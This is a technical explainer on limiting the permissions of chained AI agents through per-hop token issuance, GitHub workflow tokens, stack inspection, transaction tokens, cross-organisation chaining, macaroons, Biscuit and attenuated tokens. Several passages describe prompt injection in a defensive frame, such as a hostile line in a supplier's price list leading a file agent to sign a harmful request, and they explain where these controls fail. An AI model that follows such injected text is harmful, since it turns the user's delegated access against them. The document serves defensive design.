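The user's token has only the scope "user-input", which doesn't include calling tools, although Outshift describes the new token as narrower. The tool permissions are new, and they depend on the checks. The language model chooses which tools to request, so a prompt injection can change `Q_i`. It can't change `G_i` directly, so the checks have to catch the bad request. When a tool receives the token, CASA validates it but does not repeat the checks.

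### Letting every caller limit the next

The ceiling limits an agent to what the user may do. A stricter rule also limits it to what every agent above it may do.

GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs such as testing code, applies this rule to its tokens. A developer writes a workflow file that lists the jobs, and one workflow can call another. GitHub creates a new token for each job and limits it to the repository that contains the workflow. The token expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. The developer can list the token's permissions in the workflow file:

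```
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: write
```

This list lets the job read the repository's contents and edit its issues. When GitHub (2021) introduced such lists, it set the rule that any permission left out "will be set to none."

The rule applies only if there is a list. If the developer leaves it out, the job gets the repository's default permissions, which can give it more access than an incomplete list would. For years the default included both reading and writing. GitHub (2023) considered that too permissive and made the default read-only for new enterprises and independent organisations. Existing ones kept their settings, and new organisations within an enterprise take the enterprise's setting. GitHub still warns that organisations and repositories created before February 2023 have read-write defaults.

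When workflows call one another, up to ten levels deep, each can keep or reduce the permissions it receives but can't raise them. GitHub's *Reusable workflows* gives the example of workflow A calling B, which calls C. If A's token can only read packages, then neither B nor C can write them. As a formula:

```
P_i = Q_i ∩ P_(i-1)
```

This keeps everything within the permissions at the top, but the top then needs every permission used at any level below it. In Maya's chain, the planner would have to hold mail.send, crm.read and files.read to pass the last two down. Under fresh issuance with a ceiling, the planner holds only mail.send.

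The nesting rule covers GitHub's token but not the other credentials a job may use, such as the passwords and keys that companies store as "secrets" for their workflows. In its security plans for the year, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that secrets can pass automatically from a calling workflow to the one it calls, exposing them to code that nobody explicitly approved. GitHub planned to tie each secret to particular workflows instead.

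A job may also be able to get credentials from another issuer. GitHub's "id-token" permission lets a job request a short-lived identity token for cloud providers such as AWS, though GitHub says the permission gives no power to change a repository. The job can use the token to assume an AWS role, whose policy determines what the job may do at AWS. A job that can only read its repository on GitHub could therefore delete a company's files at AWS if the role's policy allows it. A ceiling covers the whole chain only if every issuer in the chain applies it.

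Red Hat built a demonstration in 2026 that applies the strict rule to AI agents. Its policy lets an agent read a department's documents only if the user may read them and the agent may serve that department. Bob, a fictional user, can read finance and administration documents. An agent named summarizer-tech serves finance and engineering, so Bob can use it only on finance documents. An agent that serves every department still can't show Bob the HR guidelines, because he can't read them himself.

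For longer chains, Red Hat's rule intersects the permissions of every member. Suppose summarizer-tech asks for a second opinion from reviewer-ops, which serves engineering and administration. Red Hat gives the document counts for the first two rows below, and the last row follows from its rule:

| Who is reading | Departments left | Documents available, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Bob himself | Finance, administration | 3 |
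| Bob through summarizer-tech | Finance | 2 |
| Bob through summarizer-tech and reviewer-ops | None | 1, which is public |

If Bob used reviewer-ops directly, it could read the administration document for him. Adding summarizer-tech between them removes that access. Maya would have the same problem. Her planner may only send mail, her researcher may only read the CRM and her file agent may only read files. The three share no permission, so the file agent couldn't open anything. To make her report possible, an operator would have to let the planner and the researcher read the supplier folder too.

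Under a user ceiling, the planner can get the contents of files through the file agent even though no rule lets the planner read files. Maya's report depends on this. But a company might want to keep confidential documents from an agent that can send mail, even when that agent works through a helper. The strict rule is one way to do this, because it intersects the permissions of the whole chain and so stops the helper from reading the documents on the agent's behalf.

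Red Hat's demonstration rejects any agent request that doesn't include a user, so an agent can't act on its own. A newly installed agent also starts with no permissions. The example in Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) is an agent named summarizer-everything, which has no capabilities until someone adds it to the policy.

In the demonstration, Red Hat's policy engine takes every agent in the chain into account, whereas the token exchange standard treats earlier actors as informational. The demonstration also reverses the usual arrangement by putting the agent in the token's subject field and the user inside "act". A resource that follows the standard would conclude that Bob was acting for the agent.

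The agents never handle tokens. A proxy beside the agent service intercepts each request and performs the token exchange, and the document service then queries the policy engine to determine whether to allow access. Narrowing an agent's permissions takes one policy change, with no need to reinstall the agent.

### An older version in Java

Java had a similar problem in the 1990s, when web browsers ran strangers' programs alongside trusted system code. Those programs could call the trusted code, which could open files. *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) describes how Java examined the call stack, the list of procedures that have started but not finished, before a dangerous operation. It worked back from the newest procedure and refused the operation if it found code that the policy didn't allow to perform it.

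In *Access Control based on Execution History*, Abadi and Fournet (2003) describe the permissions of running code as the intersection of the permissions of everything on the stack. Red Hat's rule does the same for a chain of agents. Java also let trusted code explicitly switch on one of its own permissions, in which case the search of the stack stopped there and allowed the operation. A trusted library could then read a font file for a program that wasn't allowed to read files. Abadi and Fournet regard such exceptions as dangerous unless the trusted code first checks what it is doing. An exception like this would let Maya's file agent open the supplier folder without giving the planner and the researcher permission to read it.

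Wallach and Felten report that if the search reached the end of the stack without finding an answer, Netscape refused the operation, while Sun and Microsoft allowed it. Wallach and Felten also showed that a program could pass its security state as an extra argument in each call, and they extended this to calls between computers. An access token that carries its actor chain works in much the same way.

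Abadi and Fournet found a gap in stack inspection that also affects agents. Suppose A calls B, B finishes, and A then calls C. B's result may influence what A asks C to do, but the check ignores B because B is no longer on the stack. In Maya's chain, the file agent reads a hostile document and returns text to the researcher, which passes it to the planner. When the planner then requests a token to send mail, the actor chain contains only Maya and the planner. The file agent has finished, so the issuer cannot tell that the file agent's text is shaping the email.

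Their remedy was to keep a history. Each time a piece of code runs, the program's current permissions shrink to those that the code also has, and they stay reduced after it finishes. Code can restore its own permissions only by an explicit step. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann later objected that this approach, though safe, can block properly authorised code.

It would block Maya's planner. The file agent can't send mail, so once that agent had run, the planner couldn't either, and the report would not go out unless something restored the permission. In Java, a programmer could decide in advance which results were safe to accept and write that into the code. If the planner's language model decided instead, it would do so after reading the supplier's text.

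## Limiting each token to one hop

A token that permits only files.read is still a string of text that anyone can copy. Fresh issuance keeps its permissions small, and four other fields limit what people can do with it: the audience, the expiry, a link to a secret key, and the actor chain. In simplified form, the file agent's token for the file store could look like this:

```
{
  "sub":   "maya@example.com",
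  "act":   { "sub": "file-agent",
             "act": { "sub": "researcher",
                      "act": { "sub": "planner" } } },
  "aud":   "https://files.example.com",
  "scope": "files.read",
  "exp":   1796126700,               // 12:05 UTC, 1 Dec 2026
  "cnf":   { "jkt": "hQ3fT9..." }    // fingerprint of the file agent's key
}
```

Suppose an attacker finds a copy of this token in a log at 12:01:

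| What the attacker tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Present the token to the CRM | Refused, because the audience is the file store |
| Present it to the file store at 12:06 | Refused, because it has expired |
| Present it to the file store at 12:02 from another computer | Refused, because the attacker lacks the file agent's key |
| Take over the file agent and make the request from there at 12:02 | Accepted |

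### Audience and expiry

The audience check protects against dishonest recipients as well as thieves. When the researcher calls the file agent, it hands over a token. A compromised file agent could try that token at the CRM, but the CRM would refuse it because the token names the file agent as its audience. If several services share one audience, such as "example.com", the check doesn't protect them from one another.

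The file agent can still exchange the researcher's token at the issuer, as the design intends. A compromised file agent can therefore request anything that policy allows it to have.

Expiry stops an attacker from using an old token, but Goswami (2025) notes in *Agentic JWT* that agents can make thousands of calls an hour. At 3,600 calls an hour, an agent can make 300 calls before a five-minute token expires. Expiry also does little against an attacker who controls the agent, because the agent can ask for a new token when the old one runs out.

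### Proof of possession

With proof of possession, a stolen token is useless on its own. The file agent creates a key pair, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the issuer. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token's "cnf" field. The agent signs each request with its private key, and the file store checks the signature against the fingerprint. The private key never leaves the agent, so an attacker can't get it from a log or network traffic.

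This also prevents agents from using forwarded tokens. If the researcher passes its token to the file agent, the file agent can't use it without the researcher's key, so it has to get its own token.

An attacker who can run code inside the file agent can usually also use its key. A file agent misled by a line in a price list signs the harmful request itself, with a valid signature. Many systems don't check for a key at all. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) recommends tying tokens to their senders but acknowledges that most deployed access tokens are still bearer tokens.

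### The actor chain

The actor chain only prevents misuse if someone acts on it. For example, the file store could refuse requests that came through an agent the company has suspended, or an investigator could use the chain to find out who started a job.

The issuer writes the whole chain, and Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that the delegating agents leave no evidence of their own. If the issuer wrongly records that the planner called the researcher, the planner has signed nothing that could confirm or refute it. The chain also lists names without the limits that applied at each hop. Key binding doesn't supply evidence from the earlier agents. McGuinness (2026) explains in *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* that the key field in the proposed OAuth profile for actor chains covers only the agent now presenting the token, and that the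 profile has no standard signed record of earlier agents' keys.

Liu and colleagues propose adding a record for each hop that lists the delegating agent, the receiving agent and the scope. The issuer would sign the record, and the delegating agent could sign it too. A resource could then compare the permissions before and after each hop. This check was missing when Donno and colleagues added a permission to a healthcare request.

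Their proposal requires each hop's scope to be no broader than the previous hop's. Fresh issuance with a ceiling doesn't follow that rule, so the records for Maya's chain would have to show that each agent stayed within her permissions rather than its caller's.

### Uber's system

Uber issues a new token for every hop. The company began by trying to find out who was behind its agents' actions. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks an agent to look into an alert. A second agent finds that the alert is misconfigured, and a third opens a code change to correct its threshold. The change carries the third agent's name, and nobody can trace it to the engineer.

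In the system they described in May 2026, an engineer's request goes from an Oncall Agent to an Investigation Agent and then to a tool:

1. The program that hosts the Oncall Agent gets a signed identity from SPIRE, a system that issues identities to running programs. This identifies the program but not the agent inside it.
2. Uber's development kit for agents asks the issuer for a token. It uses the SPIRE identity to authenticate, and supplies the agent's details, the token from any incoming call and the name of the next recipient.
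3. The issuer looks up the agent in a registry and checks that this program is allowed to host it. A program can't get a token for an agent that it isn't registered to run.
4. The issuer creates a token that lasts for minutes, with the Investigation Agent as its audience, and records the engineer and the Oncall Agent in the actor chain.
5. The Investigation Agent checks the token's signature and audience. It then gets its own token in the same way, for the MCP Gateway, a server that stands between the agents and Uber's internal systems.
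6. The gateway verifies the new token, checks whether policy allows this tool call and removes sensitive data where necessary. It then passes the call to the service that does the work.

The actor chain grows by one agent at each hop:

| Token held by | Audience | Actor chain |
|---|---|---|
| Oncall Agent | Investigation Agent | Engineer, Oncall Agent |
| Investigation Agent | MCP Gateway | Engineer, Oncall Agent, Investigation Agent |

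Uber based the exchange on RFC 8693 but customised it. The issuer establishes who is calling and on whose behalf, and the gateway decides which tools they may use. In Maya's chain, by contrast, the issuer decides on permissions when it creates the token. With Uber's arrangement, a policy change at the gateway can affect the next call even if the current token hasn't expired. The gateway can also take both the engineer and the agents into account.

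The disadvantage is that the last token's audience is the gateway, which provides access to many services. A thief who could use that token might reach any tool that policy allows for that engineer and agent. Protection then depends on the gateway's policies, which Uber makes mandatory only for systems it considers high risk.

Uber's teams had already built agents before this system existed. Uber considered handling the token exchange in a proxy between agents, but put it in its development kit because a request's context begins in the agent application. Uber is now moving the older agents to a standard client that gets the tokens and extends the chain automatically. An agent that still makes calls the old way can leave a gap in the chain.

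Mathew and colleagues report that thousands of internal agents have adopted the system. The 99th-percentile time for a token exchange is consistently below 40 milliseconds. Most values in their graph, which covers a few days in spring 2026, are below 10 milliseconds. These figures are for one exchange, but a task may involve dozens of tool calls and delegations.

The engineers don't report how much damage the system has prevented, how many calls it has refused, or how many tokens have been misused, and they don't compare it with the service identities their agents used before. So Uber's experience is good evidence that a large company can issue a token for every hop, but not that doing so reduces harm. The engineers also describe no proof of possession for the tokens passed between agents. Unless another layer of Uber's network prevents it, someone who copied a token could reuse it at the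 same recipient until it expired. Uber plans to add context-dependent permissions and human approval of risky actions in the next layer.

### Several agents in one program

Uber's registry connects an agent to the program that hosts it. If Maya's planner and researcher ran inside the same program, that connection alone would not be enough to tell them apart. Each could ask for tokens in the other's name, or read the other's tokens from memory.

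Goswami addresses this by identifying an agent by what it is made of. A small library runs inside the program and computes a checksum, a short code that changes if any of its inputs change. The inputs are the agent's prompt template, the names and descriptions of its tools, and its configuration. A token request then works as follows:

1. Before deployment, an operator registers each agent's checksum and public key with the issuer, along with the workflows the agents may carry out.
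2. When the researcher tries to call the CRM, the library works out which agent is running. It does this partly by inspecting the call stack, as Java did before dangerous operations.
3. The library computes the researcher's checksum again and sends it to the issuer with the program's own credentials and the current workflow step.
4. The issuer compares the checksum with the registered one. It also checks that the approved workflow includes this step and that the chain of agents leading to it is valid.
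5. The issuer creates a token for this agent and this step, tied to the agent's own key.

This makes it harder for an agent to gain abilities unnoticed. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever an agent's tools change, and here the issuer would enforce it. If a developer gave the file agent a tool for sending mail, the agent's checksum would change, and the agent would get no more tokens until someone registered the new version.

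The drawback is that even a small edit to a prompt requires a new registration. New workflows need registering too, unless the operator turns off workflow tracking and gives up some of the protection.

A prompt injection in a supplier's document may not change the checksum, because the checksum covers the prompt template and not the text the agent adds while it runs, which often comes from tools. Goswami acknowledges that legitimate changes to the prompt are hard to distinguish from injections, and that the method for separating them still needs testing in a range of real situations. The workflow check could still catch an injected instruction that led to an unapproved step.

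The library is also a weak point because it runs in the same program as the agents. It sends its own checksum with each request, but an attacker who altered the library could make it send the expected checksum. An optional version of the scheme uses secure hardware to verify the software.

Goswami tested a prototype on a set of agents that find and patch vulnerable packages in a code repository. Only the patcher needed write permission. The plan was to run twelve kinds of attack against ordinary OAuth tokens and then the new ones. According to the paper, the prototype blocked every attack and added less than two milliseconds of delay. The paper leaves the full results to a later publication, so the number of attempts and the rate of wrongly refused requests are unknown.

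### One token for the whole chain

Transaction tokens do almost the opposite of Uber's system. One token travels unchanged through the whole call chain, so every service sees the same facts about the original request. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (*Transaction Tokens*, 2026) designed them for a trust domain, which is a group of systems under one set of security policies, such as one company's systems.

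In their example, a customer buys 100 Microsoft shares. The service that receives the order exchanges the customer's access token for a transaction token, which identifies the customer and records the action, the share and the quantity. It also has a transaction number, a scope of "trade.stocks" and a lifetime of six minutes. Each service passes the token to the next unchanged. If an attacker controls a service in the middle and changes 100 shares to 10,000, the issuer's signature no longer matches.

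This could help when agents lose the user's original instructions. Maya's transaction token could record that the job is a supplier report for her manager and that it may use only the shared supplier folder. If the researcher then asked for every document that mentions a supplier, the file store could apply the token's limit instead of the researcher's broader request. Someone first has to write those limits down, as with OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests.

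The drawback of using one token at every service is that its audience has to be the whole trust domain, so any service that receives the token can present it to any other. Tulshibagwale and colleagues state that the tokens do not resist replay, so an attacker can reuse a captured one. A service could record each transaction number and reject repeats, but this is hard when several copies of the service run without sharing records.

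A transaction token also doesn't prove who is presenting it. The draft forbids services from using it for authentication or as an ordinary access token, so they need another way to identify the caller. Once the mail service had identified the caller, it could accept Maya's token from the planner and refuse it from the file agent, but only if it had a rule about which agents may send mail.

### Replacing a transaction token

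Version 11 of the draft, from July 2026, is not entirely clear about whether a service may replace the token partway along the chain. Its main rules require each service to pass on the token it received without changing it. The section on security, however, says what the issuer must do if a service asks to exchange a transaction token for another. It warns that replacing tokens may defeat their main purpose. The draft once had more to say about replacement, but the editors removed that text after version 06 and left only these precautions:

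| Part of the token | What a replacement may do |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Stay the same or shrink, never expand |
| Other details | Include additional ones |
| User, transaction number and audience | Nothing, they must stay the same |
| Lifetime | Exceed that of the old token, if the old one has not yet expired |
| Record of services that requested earlier tokens | Extend it, but never drop it |

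A token's scope can't widen mid-chain, but replacing the token can extend its lifetime. An attacker who controlled a service could therefore keep a transaction going by replacing the token repeatedly. The draft recommends limiting the number of replacements when they extend the lifetime, but doesn't require it.

The same restriction applies at the start of the chain. The first transaction token may not permit more than the token the issuer exchanged for it, and if the issuer can't determine the earlier token's scope, it has to refuse. Permissions can therefore only shrink from the entry point onwards, as they do in GitHub's nested workflows. These are the numbers of permissions in Maya's chain, if each replacement drops whatever the remaining agents don't need:

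| Agent | One unchanged token | A replacement at each agent | Fresh issuance with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Researcher | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| File agent | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The file agent does equally well with replacement and with fresh issuance, but the planner has to carry the other agents' permissions.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an extension for AI agents, recommends that an agent replace its transaction token before calling another service, and requires this wherever services enforce limits on the chain. Each replacement updates "agentic_ctx", a field added by the extension that identifies the first and most recent agents and counts the agents in the chain. The field can also record the lowest level of assurance that the company has assigned to any of them.

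If Maya's company rated the planner "high", the researcher "medium" and the file agent "low", the file store would receive a count of three and a level of "low". It could use these to allow reading but refuse deletion, or to refuse any request that had passed through more than two agents. An investigator would need the issuer's log to identify the agents in the middle of a long chain.

In the extension, Raut departs from the token exchange standard by keeping the "act" field fixed throughout the transaction. The field therefore continues to identify the agent that obtained the original access token, not the agent now acting. A file store that relied on "act" in the standard way would identify the planner as the caller when the caller was the file agent.

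The extension also keeps tokens away from the language model. Token exchange must not be one of the model's tools, and no token may appear in its prompt or output. Ordinary code around the model must get the tokens and check any model output it uses in a request. A prompt injection therefore can't make the model reveal a token, but it can still make the model request a harmful tool call, for which the surrounding code will then try to get a token.

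Raut relies on a replacement procedure in the main draft, but that draft now contains only the precautions. Anyone who builds the extension has to work out the rest of the procedure.

### When the next hop is in another organisation

Suppose one of Maya's suppliers, Northgate, keeps its safety certificates on its own server. The file agent needs one for the report, but Northgate's server accepts only tokens from Northgate's issuer, which has had no previous contact with the file agent.

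OAuth identity chaining joins the two issuers. Schwenkschuster and colleagues set out the following steps, here applied to Maya's report:

1. The file agent finds out which issuer protects Northgate's server.
2. It presents its current token to the issuer at Maya's company and asks for an authorisation grant. This is a signed statement that Northgate's issuer can accept in return for an access token.
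3. The company's issuer decides whether to allow this. If it does, it creates a grant with Northgate's issuer as the audience.
4. The file agent presents the grant to Northgate's issuer, which checks the signature, identifies Maya and applies its own policy.
5. If Northgate's issuer agrees, it creates an access token for the certificate server.

Either issuer can refuse. Let `Q` be what the file agent asks for, `G_A` what the company allows and `G_B` what Northgate allows. Ideally the token would permit only what is in all three:

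```
P = Q ∩ G_A ∩ G_B
```

The draft doesn't guarantee this result. The company's issuer has to check that the requested scope doesn't exceed that of the token it receives, but the rules for Northgate's issuer don't include a similar check against the grant. The two organisations may also use different names for permissions. The draft leaves the format open and says only that both sides need to agree on what the information means. If the company writes "documents.read" to mean one certificate, and Northgate takes it to mean every document in Maya's account, the file agent can get too much access even though both issuers followed the procedure.

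Northgate's issuer also has to trust the company's public key and the company's right to issue grants. It can't directly verify that Maya logged in or asked for a report. The company's issuer may add, change or remove information before signing the grant, sometimes for good reasons such as privacy, and may translate Maya's username into the one Northgate uses. An attacker who took over the company's issuer could sign a grant for any of the company's users, and Northgate's own policy would be the main limit on what that grant could obtain.

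Northgate also can't be sure that the file agent was entitled to use the token it exchanged. Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend that the first issuer check this, so that a thief can't use a stolen token from one company to gain access at another. They accept that some deployments won't check.

Because the grant is a bearer token, the draft suggests short lifetimes, single use and a check of the client's identity. In its example, the grant and the resulting access token each last 60 seconds. The draft also recommends addressing the grant to only one issuer, because otherwise Northgate's issuer could present it to a third organisation in place of the file agent.

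Northgate should not issue a refresh token, which a client can use to get new access tokens without going back to the first issuer. The file agent could use it to keep reading certificates after Maya's company had withdrawn her access. Without a refresh token, the agent has to return to the company for a new grant once the old grant is no longer usable.

Liu and colleagues would put their records of each delegation into the grant. Northgate's issuer could then check each hop before issuing a token, and a record signed by the planner would give it some evidence that doesn't depend on the company's issuer alone.

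### AAuth

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, has designed a separate protocol, AAuth, for agents that call services in other organisations. In *AAuth Protocol*, Hardt (2026) argues that OAuth clients have no identity of their own because each issuer assigns them a different one. In AAuth, every agent has its own identifier and signing key, which any service can verify without registering the agent first. The agent signs every request, so proof of possession is built in.

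AAuth divides the decision between two servers. Maya's person server represents her, handles her consent and manages what her agents may do. An access server applies the policy of the resource. In the version from July 2026, Hardt describes the exchange between them:

1. The file agent asks Northgate's certificate server for access and receives a signed description of the access it needs.
2. The file agent sends this description to Maya's person server.
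3. The person server gets Maya's consent if necessary and passes the description to Northgate's access server.
4. The access server applies Northgate's policy and returns a token, which the person server gives to the file agent.
5. The file agent uses the token in a signed request to the certificate server.

Here the request for permission starts with a description that the resource has signed, so the two organisations are less likely to interpret the same scope differently. Northgate's access server still has to trust Maya's person server about who she is and what she agreed to.

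The person server can also keep a record of the task, which Hardt calls a mission. The agent describes in ordinary language what it intends to do, and Maya and her person server approve it. The person server can then have a person or an AI system decide whether each later request fits that description. For example, a mission could state that Maya wants only current suppliers.

The September 2026 version keeps this four-party arrangement and sets out call chaining for requests that pass through more than one resource. If Northgate's server had to call a testing laboratory to complete the file agent's request, the laboratory's side would have to decide whether to authorize a caller it had no direct agreement with. Call chaining connects this request to the earlier one, and the protocol includes a check of the upstream token, which is the token from the earlier call. Hardt deliberately leaves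 out a field listing the whole delegation chain, so the laboratory would have to trust the earlier issuer's token for what happened before and would not receive a full list of agents like the one Uber's gateway gets.

AAuth also has sub-agents, which get their authorisation through a parent agent. A sub-agent cannot have its own sub-agents, so if the researcher is the planner's sub-agent, the file agent cannot be the researcher's sub-agent.

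### Status of the drafts

Identity chaining is the closest to becoming a standard. Several of the other proposals are individual drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which it does not endorse.

| Draft | Latest version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identity chaining (Schwenkschuster and colleagues) | 17, July 2026 | In the queue for publication as a proposed standard |
| Transaction tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | 11, July 2026 | Working group has reached consensus; submission to the IETF's steering group planned for December 2026 |
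| Transaction tokens for agents (Raut) | 03, October 2026 | Individual draft, intended as informational |
| AAuth (Hardt) | 11, September 2026 | Individual draft |
| Delegation records (Liu and colleagues) | 00, June 2026 | Individual draft, due to expire on 8 December 2026 |
| Actor receipts (McGuinness) | April 2026 | Experimental proposal; the April text expired in October |

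## Tokens that their holders can narrow but not widen

Under fresh issuance, the file agent has to contact the issuer before it can open a supplier's document. The researcher could instead make the file agent's token from its own token. This is usually called attenuation, which means making a new token from an existing one so that the new token permits no more than the original.

Let `Q_i` now be the permissions that the caller chooses to pass on to agent `i`:

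```
P_i = P_(i-1) ∩ Q_i
```

GitHub applies the same rule to nested workflows, but here the calling agent creates each new token, and the issuer is not involved after the first. The first token limits the whole chain, much as a ceiling does under fresh issuance. If the planner's token for Tom lacks payments.create, no agent further down can use that token to pay his invoice.

A dishonest agent could still try to write extra permissions into a token it makes. The resource needs a way to detect this without contacting the issuer.

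### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) solved this for web services with a bearer token made up of an ID, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a short code. The code comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message. Anyone who has both the key and the message can reproduce the code, but nobody can work out the key from the code.

In one of their examples, a storage service holds numbered chunks of data. It computes a first code from a random ID and a root key that only it knows. To add a caveat, the holder uses the current code as the key for the next one:

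| Message added | New code | What the macaroon permits |
|---|---|---|
| Random ID | 90..fc, made with the root key | Everything |
| chunk ∈ {100..500} | f5..30, made with 90..fc | Any operation on chunks 100 to 500 |
| operation == read | 0a..9f, made with f5..30 | Reading chunks 100 to 500 |

A macaroon contains only its latest code. Someone who receives the third macaroon can add another caveat, because 0a..9f is the key for the next step. To remove the read-only caveat they would need f5..30, which the sender did not pass on. The storage service repeats the calculation from its root key and checks that the final code matches. It also requires every caveat to be satisfied, so a holder cannot widen access by adding one.

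A caveat can also require proof from a third party. Suppose an online forum keeps its users' data at the storage service. The forum narrows its macaroon to reading one chunk, then adds a caveat requiring a login service to confirm that the user is Bob. Bob's browser gets this confirmation, itself a macaroon that may last only seconds, and presents both macaroons to the storage service. The storage service needs no prior arrangement with the login service, because the caveat contains an encrypted copy of the key for checking the confirmation. A similar caveat could require fresh proof that nobody has cancelled the token.

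The main drawback is that a service needs the root key to check a macaroon, and anyone with the root key can also create macaroons. If Maya's CRM, mail service and file store shared a root key, an attacker who broke into the CRM could forge permission to send mail. With separate root keys, the planner would have to start with a macaroon from each service.

### Biscuit

Biscuit, a later format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures, so a resource can check a token without being able to create one. On the podcast *Security Cryptography Whatever*, Biscuit's creator, Geoffroy Couprie, called the macaroon design very elegant but objected that creating and verifying a token require the same secret.

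A Biscuit token is a list of blocks. The issuer signs the first block together with a new public key, and gives the holder the matching private key. To narrow the token, the holder writes a block of restrictions, adds another new public key, and signs both with the private key it received. It then passes on the longer token with only the newest private key. The next holder can add a block but can't remove one, because removing one would need a private key it never had. A holder can also seal a token so that nobody can add to it.

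The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts Biscuit, lists implementations in Rust, Java, Haskell, Python and JavaScript. Biscuit uses a logic language for its restrictions, so every resource has to run a small logic engine to check them. An early readme, *Biscuit authentication and authorization token*, puts revocation outside the project's goals. Tokens expire by themselves, but cancelling one sooner requires a separate record.

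### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

Macaroons are bearer tokens, and developers commonly use Biscuit that way too. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, ties each token to its holder's key and fits the idea into OAuth. In the latest version, from June 2026, Maya's report would work like this:

1. The issuer gives the planner a first token. It contains the planner's public key, the tools that the chain may use and the greatest depth that the chain may reach.
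2. The planner writes a token for the researcher, puts the researcher's public key in it and signs it with its own private key.
3. The researcher does the same for the file agent.
4. The file agent sends all three tokens to the file store, with a signed statement of the call it wants to make.

Every token after the first includes a hash of its parent, a short fingerprint of the parent's exact contents. Suppose the planner is preparing similar reports for Maya and Tom and holds a token for each. Both tokens contain the same planner key. Without the hash, someone could present a token derived from Maya's with Tom's as its parent, and it would pass the signature check. The file store would then record the call under Tom's job. The hash prevents this because it matches only Maya's token.

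The first token has depth 0, and each new one adds 1. A holder may lower the chain's maximum depth for the agents below it but can't raise it. A token also can't expire later than its parent.

The permissions can cover a tool's arguments as well as the tool. For example, the planner's token could allow the send_mail tool only if "to" is Maya's manager and "body" is anything. If a token restricts at least one of a tool's arguments, Niyikiza requires the resource to reject any argument the token doesn't list. Otherwise, an attacker could leave "to" alone and put an outside address in "bcc". The call must also include every listed argument. If the token restricts none of a tool's arguments, the agent may use the tool freely.

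Here is the researcher's token with two that it might make for the file agent:

| | Researcher's token | Valid token for the file agent | Rejected token for the file agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1, maximum 2 | 2, maximum 2 | 2, maximum 2 |
| Expires | 12:20 | 12:10 | 12:10 |
| crm_lookup | Any arguments | Not included | Not included |
| read_file, "path" | prices.pdf or contract.pdf | prices.pdf | prices.pdf or dispute.pdf |

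The researcher can create and sign the rejected token, and its signature, depth, expiry and parent hash are all correct. The file store rejects it only when it compares the token's list of files with the parent's and finds that the parent's doesn't include dispute.pdf. In macaroons each step can only add a restriction, but here each token states its permissions afresh, so protection depends on that comparison. Niyikiza acknowledges that a resource that skips the comparison limits nothing. Under fresh issuance the file store has much less to get right, because it checks one token and the issuer has already worked out the permissions.

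Comparing two restrictions can be surprisingly hard. An earlier version of the draft, from March 2026, let tokens express limits as formulas, and Niyikiza warned there about a parent that says `amount < 10000` and a child that says:

```
(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000
```

Although the child begins with the parent's condition, it allows any amount below a million because `&&` takes precedence over `||`. The June version leaves formulas out of its core rules and keeps simple kinds of limit, such as an exact value, a range or a list. It also specifies which kinds can replace which. If a parent allows any amount up to €100, the child may allow "exactly €50" but not "€50 or €75", because replacing a range with a list isn't one of the permitted changes. Niyikiza is testing these rules with automated tools. They have found no counterexample with up to eight constraints and eight values,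 which is encouraging but doesn't prove the rules correct.

### Checking the whole chain

The file store performs its checks in a fixed order and refuses the call as soon as one fails:

1. It checks the size of the chain and looks for repeated token IDs.
2. It verifies the first token's signature with the issuer's public key, then checks that token's depth, expiry and contents.
3. It verifies each later token's signature with the key named in the parent. It then compares the depth, expiry, tools and arguments with the parent's, and checks the parent hash.
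4. It confirms that the number of tokens matches the depth given in the last one.
5. It checks that the last token permits this tool with these arguments.
6. It verifies the file agent's signed statement, which has to name the same tool and arguments. Niyikiza recommends accepting a statement only within about 30 seconds of its creation.

The file store verifies each token's signature before it interprets the rest of the token, so an attacker can't use malformed contents to crash the store. It checks the agent's statement last because a genuine signature proves nothing if the chain behind it is invalid.

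None of these steps needs a network connection. But for payments, deletions and other calls that shouldn't happen twice, the resource also has to keep a record of which statements it has already accepted. If several servers could accept the same statement, they have to share that record.

Niyikiza leaves out the user's name, on the grounds that any delegating agent could fill in any name. The HR system in Alibaba's example, which returns only the named employee's records, would therefore have to get the employee's identity another way or rely on a limit that fixes the employee number.

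On the OAuth mailing list in June 2026, Neil Madden pointed out that someone who receives a narrowed macaroon can't recover the broader one, whereas here the broader tokens travel with the chain and remain valid. Niki Niyikiza replied that this was deliberate, because a planner may need to derive several tokens and still make calls of its own. The file agent can read the planner's token but can't use it without the planner's key. If that key leaked, anyone who had both the key and a copy of the chain could act as the planner until the planner's token expired.

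### The Agent Delegation Chain

Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, proposes a close relative of these tokens, with the same parent hash and the same field names for depth. When an agent asks for a set of permissions, the new token gets whatever the request and the parent have in common, so even an excessive request produces a valid token. The resource still checks every link. The two drafts differ in several details:

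| | Niyikiza, June 2026 | Asor, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Tools and their arguments | Scopes such as crm.read, plus separate limits |
| Adding a limit lower in the chain | Only if the parent leaves that tool's arguments unrestricted | Always possible |
| User and audience | User left out, audience optional | Both required |
| Cancelled tokens | Outside the draft | Resource consults a list, which may be a stored copy |
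| A maximum depth of 3 allows | Four tokens | Three tokens |

The field in the last row has the same name in both, which can mislead anyone who mixes the two. Asor hopes the drafts will converge.

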